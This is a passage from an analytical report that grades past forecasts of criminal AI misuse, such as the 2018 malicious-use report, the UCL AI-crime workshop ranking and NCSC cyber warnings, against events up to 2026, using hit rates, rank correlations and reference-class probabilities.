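The claims about the character of attacks did worse:

- Attacks would become more effective. In the largest phishing test, AI-tailored emails drew more clicks than generic ones but less than half as many as a human expert's.
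- Attacks would become more finely targeted. Criminals have mostly used AI to polish mass messages.
- Attacks would become harder to attribute. Google could not name the group behind the automated attack it reported in November 2026. But several state-backed groups came to light because they used commercial models, whose makers could see their requests.
- Attacks would more often exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Attackers did target AI systems, but mostly through flaws in the ordinary software around them.

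Near the end of the report, Brundage and colleagues make a comparison that is much easier to get wrong. They thought it would probably prove "much harder to secure humans from manipulation attacks" than to secure computer systems. Fraud figures support this. Investment fraud and business email compromise, which both depend mainly on deceiving someone, made up more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. AI can also repair software, as it did in DARPA's contest, and each repair protects every computer that installs it, but no such fix exists for people.

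Other evidence weighs against the claim. People were hard to manipulate politically for long, since most of the effect of talking to a persuasive AI faded within months. Computers became harder to defend, as attackers exploited newly published flaws faster and AI did more of the hacking in 2026. The two kinds of defence also overlap, because a bank that blocks a suspicious payment uses a computer to protect a person. The claim is right about fraud so far, unsupported for politics, and weaker in 2026 than it would have seemed two years earlier.

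Brundage and colleagues deserve more credit for one less famous prediction. They expected developers and regulators to increasingly limit access to powerful AI, at a time when researchers published nearly everything. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the EU's ban on nudification tools, both in 2026, fit that prediction well. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code would be enough alone, and downloadable models have since proved them right.

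### How other forecasters scored

Other track records depend just as much on the grader. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. A popular version of this figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the Wikipedia list that the claim cited and got 7%.

Volunteers have graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 too. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that they rated slightly less than a third true, about a third false, and the rest in between. One volunteer marked as true the statement that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which Kurzweil had attached to a false prediction of intelligent motorways. A forecaster who adds enough safe statements like this can reach almost any hit rate.

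In a 2020 follow-up, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019, and about 12% of their ratings were "true". Luu objects to reading this as 12% of predictions coming true. Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only three of the 105, or about 3%, rounded to "true". In an extreme case, if 12% of the volunteers rated every statement true and the rest rated every statement false, 12% of the ratings would be "true", but most volunteers would have rated every statement false.

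The research firm Arb tried to account for easy predictions by rating each one's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, reports the results of this work, which he commissioned to grade the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, extracted hundreds of predictions, and paid people who reported errors. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky found Asimov's record the most impressive because his predictions were detailed and not obvious. He also cites other studies of old forecasts that found hit rates of 76% and 37%, but says these are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were.

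Luu also disputes this grading. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counts as misses, and Arb marked some statements that something "may well" happen as unambiguously right. By Luu's rule, nothing in the 2018 report's list could be scored, because the report says its scenarios are not definitive forecasts.

Arb's difficulty scale suits the 2018 report better than a bare hit rate does. The four scenarios that had already happened would rate a 1. Most of the others extended a visible trend and would rate a 3. A few details would rate a 4 because they were oddly specific for early 2018, such as software that talks to ransomware victims and a machine posing as another person on a video call. Both of these came true, and they are better evidence of foresight than the 84% hit rate.

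Luu's review also shows that a high hit rate can come from cautious predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50% with much more ambitious predictions in a field he knew well, and then said readers had been too generous to him.

The closest parallel to the 2018 report is a set of four scenarios about cybersecurity in 2025, which a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, developed in 2018 with the research organisation CNA. Merrill and Weber (2025) reviewed them in *Cybersecurity futures 2025* without giving a score, sorting the results into what the forecasters got right, underestimated or missed, and what nobody could have seen. The scenarios had specific plots, such as quantum computers reaching criminal networks and an AI security network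 that splits the internet in two. Merrill and Weber mostly credit broad themes, such as sudden technological change, which favours the forecasters.

Merrill and Weber were harder on themselves about omissions. They called their failure to foresee how ransomware would develop "an ironic and unacceptable miss". The scenarios had concentrated on technology, but criminals had made ransomware much more damaging by renting out their tools to others, which was a change in the business.

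Forecasters who grade themselves can also grade individual predictions generously. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2023 that a generative AI media company would face an investigation for misuse during the 2024 US election. The report graded this prediction "Partial" and commented "Not yet, but there's still time," though by the usual standard it was a miss.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made forecasts that leave less room for interpretation. On 1 January 2018, weeks before the 2018 report came out, he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of his annual reviews of them. Anyone who disagrees with his grades can check them against the dates.

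## Scoring a ranking of threats and listing what it left out

The UCL workshop ranked threats without giving dates or probabilities, so scoring the ranking means comparing its order with the harm that followed. In February 2019, the delegates looked up to 15 years ahead. That period ends in February 2034 and is only about half over, so any score given now is interim.

### How the delegates ranked the crimes

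The organisers, Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, describe their method in *AI-enabled future crime* (2020). They invited 31 people: 14 academics, 7 from companies and 10 from the public sector, including the Home Office and the National Crime Agency. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and delegates could add their own.

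Six small groups rated the crimes on four dimensions:

- harm to victims or society;
- criminal profit, meaning how far the criminals would achieve their aim, whether that was money or terror;
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime was;
- defeatability, which is a confusing name because a high score means that the crime is hard to stop.

For each dimension, each group arranged sticky notes on a grid of 16 squares in seven columns, with the most squares in the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and rescaled them so that the average crime scored 0. This method makes people compare crimes, but it can't show that they think all of them are unlikely. The final list also had more crimes than the grid had squares, so each group probably rated only some of them.

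The organisers then combined the four scores:

severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad it would be. The ranking uses the smaller sum, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

For example, delegates rated attacks using driverless vehicles as weapons highly achievable and harmful, moderately profitable and fairly easy to stop. Invented scores that fit this description are +1.4 for achievability, −0.6 for defeatability, +1.5 for harm and +0.4 for profit. The sums are 0.8 and 1.9, and the severity is the smaller, 0.8, which is above average. If the delegates had scored achievability at −0.5 instead, the severity would have been −1.1. One mistaken rating can therefore move a crime from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

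The organisers called their choice of weights "only broadly indicative", and used the spread between groups to show how much the groups agreed. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* (2022) describes a similar exercise, with the useful addition that each participant rated how certain they were.

The paper's abstract counts 18 categories, but its text describes 20, with six of high concern, eight medium and six low. University College London's announcement also counts 20, as does Greatrix (2020), *AI enabled future crime*, a blog post from the university's policy unit. The organisers merged near-duplicates, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", but the 20 descriptions already reflect that merger. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps 18 is left over from an earlier draft, or some of the 20 shared a rating. The score below uses all 20 because each has a description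 and a concern group.

### The ranking against the record

The table gives each crime a stage as of December 2026, using the organisers' description of each category. It counts only attacks by groups and individuals, not those by armies.

| Group | Crime | Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation | 3 | Payment fraud, faked politicians |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | No case known | |
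| High | Tailored phishing | 2 | Iranian hackers using Gemini |
| High | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | No case known | |
| High | Large-scale blackmail | 2 | Extortion of 17 organisations with Claude |
| High | AI-authored fake news | 3 | Russian, Iranian and Chinese-linked campaigns |
| Medium | Military robots in criminal hands | No case known | |
| Medium | Sham AI products ("snake oil") | 2 | US penalties against two investment advisers, 2024 |
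| Medium | Data poisoning | 2 | Attempts on Gmail's spam filter |
| Medium | Learning-based cyber attacks | 3 | Automated hacking since 2025 |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | No case known | |
| Medium | Locking people out of online services | No case known | |
| Medium | Tricking face recognition | 2 | Identity checks in Hong Kong |
| Medium | Disrupting markets through trading | No case known | |
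| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms | 2 | TikTok and Romania's election |
| Low | Burglar bots | No case known | |
| Low | Evading AI detection | 2, on weak evidence | Criminals' forum posts |
| Low | AI-authored fake reviews | At least 1 | Probably much higher |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | 2, on weak evidence | Harassment by bots |
| Low | Forgery | 2 | Music streaming fraud |

Four of the six crimes ranked high have reached stage 2, as have four of the eight ranked medium and four of the six ranked low. So the ranking did not predict which crimes would happen at all. It did slightly better at predicting which would become routine, since two crimes ranked high have reached stage 3, compared with one ranked medium and none ranked low.

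A rank correlation puts the comparison in one number, where 1 means that the two orders match, 0 means no relation and −1 means that one order reverses the other. The calculation needs some assumptions:

- Crimes in the same group are tied, which ignores the eight finer levels in the paper.
- The stage stands in for harm, although a routine crime can do little damage.
- Crimes with no known malicious case are tied at the bottom, including fake reviews.
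- Every crime counts equally.

Tied crimes share an average rank. The low, medium and high groups get ranks of 3.5, 10.5 and 17.5, which are −7, 0 and +7 from the overall average of 10.5. On the outcome side, the eight crimes without a case are 6 below the average, the nine at stage 2 are 2.5 above it and the three at stage 3 are 8.5 above it. These outcome figures add up to 10 for the high group and −2 for the low group, and the medium group drops out because its own distance is 0. The correlation is

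7 × (10 + 2) / √(588 × 561) = 0.15

where 588 and 561 are the sums of the squared distances on each side. Two random orderings of 20 items would give a result at least this far from zero about half the time, so the ranking did hardly better than chance.

Changing the grades changes the correlation, but the ranking still does poorly. If fake reviews are at stage 3, which is plausible because language models write them easily, the correlation falls to about zero. A generous scorer could put impersonation at stage 4 by including sexual deepfakes, phishing at stage 3, and the disruption of AI systems at stage 2 by including attacks on companies' AI tools. With these grades, and forgery also raised to stage 3, the correlation would be only 0.26.

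The remaining years could change the correlation more. It would rise to 0.52 if driverless vehicle attacks and the disruption of AI-controlled systems both became routine by 2034 and nothing else changed.

### Driverless vehicles and hacking

The clearest failed forecast so far is attacks using driverless vehicles. *Cybercrime and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from February 2022, still described self-driving vehicles as having the potential to cause harm. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, surveyed the AI crimes known so far and named no vehicle attack, though her subject was cybercrime. The best evidence is the lack of any report, because a car driving itself into a crowd would make news around the world.

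The high rating is open to doubt because, as the organisers' paper notes, an attacker would have to override a driverless car's safety systems, which takes more skill than driving. Terrorists have kept driving the vehicles themselves. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a rented pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The paper mentions similar attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017, which probably influenced the delegates. The organisers acknowledged that current events had shaped the rankings.

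Readers could also have drawn a different lesson from the paper. Its final chart plots how harmful each crime would be against how hard it is to stop, and identifies harmful crimes that are easy to stop as the most promising targets for intervention. The delegates' ratings put vehicle attacks in that group, since barriers and traffic restrictions work whether or not anyone is driving. Using those measures is sound advice even if no driverless attack ever happens.

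Hacking, by contrast, was ranked too low. Delegates expected "learning-based" attacks to be harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could carry them out, so the formula placed the crime only in the medium group. For years they seemed right. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds* reports that an analysis of 100 million posts from underground forums found that most cybercriminals lacked the skills or resources to do much with AI. But forum posts show what ordinary criminals talk about, and the serious cases of 2025 came from state-backed groups and one capable extortionist. Automated hacking became routine that year, more than six years after the workshop, and it clearly belongs above driverless vehicles now.

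### AI-made music and the crime in last place

Delegates considered forgery the least worrying crime, in both its harm and its chance of success. The category covered art or music sold with false claims about who made it. The organisers mostly discussed paintings in their explanation, and pointed out that a physical fake has to fool a gallery or an auction house. The fraud that followed used huge numbers of songs and didn't depend on many people hearing them.

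Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs, uploaded them to streaming services and had bots play them billions of times to collect royalties. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, according to court filings cited in Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, so it was already under way when the delegates met. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. They produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 and was sentenced in October to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice calls it the department's first criminal case of this kind (*North Carolina Man Sentenced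 To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on how common AI music has become. AI-made tracks rose from about 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025 to 44% in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 such tracks a day, or more than half of uploads on peak days in June. AI-made tracks drew only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue.

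Deezer sells its detection software, so it gains from alarm about AI music. It did count uploads to its own service, though, and it says the software wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. The fraud figure is harder to check because outsiders can't see how the company decides a stream is fake.

Even on Deezer's figures, most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI music. In September 2025, Deezer (2025) put AI tracks at about 0.5% of streams. If 85% of those streams were fake, AI tracks accounted for about 5% of all fraudulent streams that year. At the 1 to 3% of streams reported in 2026, and with the same fraud rates, the share would be between 11% and 32%. Bots commit the fraud, and AI lowers the cost of the songs they play.

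The victims are mostly musicians. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so each fake stream takes a share. Deezer says it removes fraudulent streams from the pool. Services also have to remove spam tracks, and the law firm Venable (2026) cites another platform that removed more than 75 million in a year.

The delegates who ranked this crime last were wrong about whether it would work but closer on harm. Smith agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million for a scheme that lasted some seven years, while the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 alone came to $893 million. The case also fits the category only loosely, since prosecutors charged him over the fake listeners, not who wrote the songs.

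### Severe harm to one person

The organisers noticed that delegates worried most about threats that could reach many people, and usually rated severe harm to one person below harm to large numbers, even when the wider harm was smaller or vaguer. Stalking was in the low group for this reason. The organisers stressed that it does extreme damage to victims but saw "no meaningful scope for operating at scale".

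That reasoning treats the number of victims per attacker as fixed. A nudify app harms one woman or girl at a time, but thousands of people can use it, and UNICEF estimates the total at 1.2 million child victims in a year. Harassment can grow in the same way. The Edinburgh researchers found that bots for misogynistic harassment and fraud were among criminals' most successful uses of AI.

The workshop did not rank sexual deepfakes, because none of its 20 categories covered making sexual images of somebody without their consent. Deepfake pornography had already been spreading for more than a year when the delegates met. The paper does touch on related subjects: it names sexual gratification as a possible motive for crime, describes "sextortion" emails whose senders falsely claim to have compromising footage, and refers to criminals who hide pornography from automated filters.

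The format made the gap easier to miss. The sessions covered data and prediction, fake content, snooping and biometrics, and autonomous machines, so delegates started from technologies and asked what criminals might do with them. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), a review of the academic literature, instead went through areas of crime one by one. This makes it harder to overlook an offence just because it harms its victims one at a time.

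### What the lists left out

An omission counts against forecasters only if the misuse was within their scope and is missing from their text. The table compares three lists from 2018 to 2020 with misuses that later became serious or common. It covers only the lists' scenarios and categories, because a passing mention elsewhere in a document would not have told readers what to prepare for.

| Misuse | 2018 report's 19 scenarios | UCL workshop's 20 crimes | Bateman's ten financial scenarios |
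|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of private people | Absent | Absent | Only as a means of extortion |
| AI-made child sexual abuse material | Absent | Absent | Outside his scope |
| AI-assisted investment fraud | Partly, as chatbots that win trust | Partly, as sham AI products | Absent |
| Streaming fraud with AI music | Absent | Partly, as forgery, in last place | Outside his scope |

Sexual deepfakes are the most serious omission from the two general lists, since Chesney and Citron had already warned of them in 2018. The lists did include drone swarms and burglar bots.

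AI-made child abuse material is a more forgivable omission, since few people could make realistic examples in 2019. Police forces now treat it as an established crime. Maras describes Operation Cumberland, in which 19 countries cooperated in 2025 against a platform for making and sharing such material.

A later list of the crimes that worried British experts provides another check on the workshop. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a 2025 report, produced with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but growing fast in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The workshop had covered phishing directly and financial crime mainly through impersonation, but had missed the other two. In *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, Lawal and Jones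 report similar findings from a March 2025 workshop, where the crimes already under way included romance scams run by chatbots on several victims at once in different languages. The Turing Institute also helped to organise that workshop, so the two lists aren't independent.

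## Using the record to judge current threat forecasts

How past warnings about AI misuse turned out gives readers a starting estimate of how seriously to take new ones from governments, companies and researchers. The hit rate for the 2018 report ranges from 0% to 84%, depending on the date, the stage and the reading, so readers first have to pick the past cases that most resemble the new forecast.

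### From a hit rate to a starting probability

Forecasters call such a group of past cases a reference class. For a new warning about something that hasn't happened yet, the natural reference class is the scenarios that had no malicious case when the 2018 report came out. There were 17 on a strict reading and 15 on a lenient one.

A hit rate collected over almost nine years is a poor guide to the next two, and the cases did not arrive evenly. On a strict reading, none of the 17 scenarios had a case by February 2023, and five had one by December 2026, 3.8 years later. On a lenient reading, 12 scenarios still had no case in February 2023, and nine of those had one by December 2026. If the chance of a first case is the same every year, then

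chance within *t* years = 1 − (share still without a case)^(*t*/3.8)

For a two-year warning, this gives 17% on a strict reading, 1 − (12/17)^(2/3.8), and 52% on a lenient one, 1 − (3/12)^(2/3.8). Counting from 2018 instead would give 8% and 31%. The later period is the better guide because attackers now have capable language models, which they lacked in 2019.

These figures describe an average scenario. The reader then raises or lowers them for a new warning based on whether similar attacks have already happened, how fast the technology is improving, how narrowly the warning is worded, and whether anyone would find out if the attack happened.

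### One warning from start to finish

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review on 3 November 2026. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review*. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90%, and "likely" to mean about 55 to 75%, according to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*.

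The forecast's stated probability changed as the news spread. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) opens with a lower probability, "will likely face", but its headline expresses no doubt. The headline of the NCSC's own press notice, *Cyber chief* (2026), also omits the probability. Scoring the headlines would attribute to the analysts a certainty they never expressed.

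Rewritten as a checkable statement, the forecast looks like this:

- Actor and act: a criminal or state group uses AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on an operator of critical infrastructure in Britain.
- Threshold: one case, because the NCSC gave no number or size.
- Deadline: early November 2028. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, but the press notice speaks of two years.
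- Source: the victim, a court, the developer of the AI model, or two established news organisations with separate evidence. The NCSC's word alone is not enough, since it would be marking its own forecast.
- Hedge: "highly likely".

A strict reading requires AI to run at least part of the attack, either inside the malware or by directing it, while a lenient reading requires only that AI helped write the malware.

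The two-year starting figures are 17% and 52%. They are easier to adjust as odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), because multiplying odds never pushes a probability above 100%. The multipliers below are judgements.

| Step | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 17% | 52% |
| The same, as odds | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| Close relatives of this attack have already happened | × 4 | × 4 |
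| AI's hacking ability is improving faster than in 2023–2026 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| One country, one kind of target, and public proof of AI's role | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Adjusted odds | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Adjusted probability | 38% | 76% |

The largest multiplier rests on the attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed, two of which succeeded against operators of critical infrastructure, and on the extortionist who used Claude against health-care providers in 2025. If these cases justify a multiplier of 2 instead of 4, the results are 23% and 62%. If the yearly chance stays constant, the adjusted figures imply an even chance of a first case within about three years on the strict reading and one year on the lenient reading.

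Counting the attacks that could make the forecast true gives a rough check on its probability. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 as nationally significant. Suppose ten attacks a year are ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure (an invented number). If investigators publicly trace AI-powered malware in 5% of them, the chance of at least one case among the 20 attacks over two years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To reach the NCSC's 80 to 90%, they would have to trace it in about 8 to 11% of attacks. The forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, since one documented case among many attacks would make it true.

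The agency's figure is higher than both adjusted estimates, though not far above the lenient one. It may be right, because the agency's analysts also use classified intelligence and an attack can happen without the public learning that AI was involved. If no case has appeared by the deadline, a forecast of 85% will get a Brier score of 0.72 and a forecast of 38% will get 0.14. If a case meets the strict reading, the scores will be 0.02 and 0.38.

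The first of the NCSC's earlier forecasts, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead from January 2024. The agency was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, but nobody can settle this without knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The next forecast is easier to score. In the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, analysts called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" in that period, which means a 25 to 35% chance. In November 2026 Google announced an attack that AI had run from start to finish. If it counts, the forecast scores between 0.42 and 0.56, worse than a 50% forecast would. But the hackers used flaws that software makers had already fixed, so the attack may not have been "advanced". Even if it was, one such attack doesn't show that the forecast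 was wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

Another judgement from May 2025 became outdated sooner. The analysts expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, but three months later Anthropic reported the case of the lone extortionist. The analysts were right that most other attackers would adapt commercial and open-source models.

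A similar doubt appeared in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the report's judgement that autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. That judgement described early 2026, and readers who took it as a forecast for the rest of the year would have been surprised by November.

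### Limits of the record

With only five hits among 17 scenarios, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 55%, and that range doesn't account for disagreement about how to grade individual cases.

The hits are not independent either. On the lenient reading, nine scenarios had their first case after February 2023, all through language models. On the strict reading, five did, four of them through language models. The hits are therefore closer to one event than to nine, and the starting figures measure how quickly attackers took up one very useful technology. Those figures are too high for a warning that doesn't depend on language models, such as one about drone swarms, and may be too low for a warning about the next technology.

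The lag between a first case and routine use may also be getting shorter. AI phishing became routine seven and a half years after it was first demonstrated, while AI-run intrusions became routine within months of the first case. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies issued a warning that used the words "not years, it is months", quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that December.

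Faster progress doesn't guarantee that harm will arrive as fast. Martin reported that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Constantin reported that most successful attacks in the year the NCSC covered used familiar methods, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ordinary ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

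Some current threats are missing from the early lists. The most important is AI-assisted biological attack, which is not among the 19 scenarios or the UCL workshop's 20 crimes. AI systems can already produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but how much this raises the real danger is very uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

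*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, who estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

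### Better questions, and the first results

Forecasters now often write the checkable statement themselves. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack by a state would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) lists the 19 countries, the kinds of infrastructure and who may attribute an attack. A two-hour service outage or a $1 million loss was enough to count as serious disruption. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and the answer was "no". The Swiss intrusions could not have counted, because Switzerland is not in the G20.

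Metaculus, a forecasting site, hosted a similar question by the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. It was about whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave this a probability of about 1%, and it did not happen.

Both crowds scored almost perfectly, far better than the 2017 Black Hat poll did on its own question. But somebody who answered 5% to every question about a rare event would do nearly as well. These results show that crowds can resist alarm, but their ability to predict which rare events will happen remains untested until some of them do.

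A laboratory experiment provided a harder test. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate forecasts (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

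| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no significant difference. The specialists who knew most about laboratory work were furthest off, but the groups were small and chance could explain the gaps between them. A larger comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall. It covered 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, from a tournament the institute ran for 169 people in 2022.

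After seeing the laboratory results, participants lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems reasonable, since the models were from mid-2025 and participants expected later ones to help more.

Forecasts of AI's abilities, by contrast, have been too conservative. The biology panel's median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but AI had already done so when the researchers tested it.

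Something similar happened with computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the research centre GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare exploits that such worms need. The median superforecaster said 2029 and the median expert 2031. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. People have underestimated what AI can do in tests and overestimated how much it helps unskilled people do difficult things in the physical world.

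In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI gave hackers this skill. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so Halstead and Righetti advise treating the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Larger panels give dated figures that anyone can check. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and to $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These increases amount to about 14% and 22% a year. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth. The FBI's total for 2026 will be an early test, as the experts expect $25 billion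 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

The median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. That figure includes accidents, so it should not count as a forecast of misuse.

Researchers are also trying to replace the panels with AI. In tests on three hacking benchmarks, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between language models' estimates and the known answers. But the tests did not cover what attackers will do with the abilities that benchmarks measure, which is the knowledge forecasters lack.

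### Warnings that change their own outcome

A forecast of misuse can lead people to prevent what it predicts. The best-known case is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, announced in February 2019. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, also signed the announcement. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing, so it published only a small version and held back the full one, which was about twelve times as large. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied the risks.

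When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Several explanations fit that outcome. OpenAI's warning may have been mistaken because criminals had no use for machine-generated text. The model may have been too weak to be worth the trouble. Delaying the full release may have prevented misuse, or misuse may have happened without anyone noticing.

Some evidence suggests the delay did little to prevent misuse. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, so the restriction had lasted only about six months. In October Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a version of GPT-2 to submit 1,001 fake public comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho, then told the officials and withdrew them. The versions already available were evidently good enough for one of the feared uses. If the delay had held attackers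 back, misuse should have risen after the full model was released, but no wave of it appeared in 2020 or 2021.

The warning may still have had an effect in other ways. Researchers used the delay to build detectors for machine-written text. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which later allowed it to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. But the company also had a commercial reason to keep the model on its servers, so the warning doesn't fully explain that decision. Warnings can also increase misuse by making attackers aware of a dangerous tool.

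To prove that a warning worked, researchers would need to compare people who acted on it with similar people who did not. GPT-2's release doesn't allow this comparison, because everyone got the same model at the same time. Project Glasswing might, because some organisations received Claude Mythos Preview months before others could use anything similar, and researchers could compare later break-ins at the two groups. Until such studies exist, scorers should not credit a forecaster with preventing an attack unless they can name the defence that stopped it. If there was such a defence, they should also be slow to treat a year with few or no attacks as proof that the forecast was wrong.

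### Do past false alarms count against new warnings?

Some researchers think the record justifies scepticism. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to repeated alarms about AI and elections that came to little. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued more generally, in a 2023 essay for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, that false content was already plentiful and few people consumed much of it, so a larger supply would change little. They added that better fakes would also matter little, because crude ones already worked on people inclined to believe them. Their argument was about misinformation, and applying it to hacking or biology would need separate evidence.

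The opposing view is that the warnings were early rather than wrong. This fits hacking well. The sceptics had the better record from 2018 to 2024, but anyone who had learned from those years to ignore the subject would have been unprepared for 2025. It fits election deepfakes less well. Propagandists adopted them without the predicted effect on results, and there is little reason to think that more time alone will produce one. There is more reason to wait on a forecast that failed because the tools were too weak than on one that failed even though people used the tools widely.

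Some people would prepare for forecast threats even if past forecasts were often wrong, because a few of the threats are so severe. Governments already do this in other fields. For example, the British officials who compile the national risk register plan around a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and judge how likely attacks are over two years, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

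An expected-loss calculation tests both views. Preparation is worth its cost if

chance × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost

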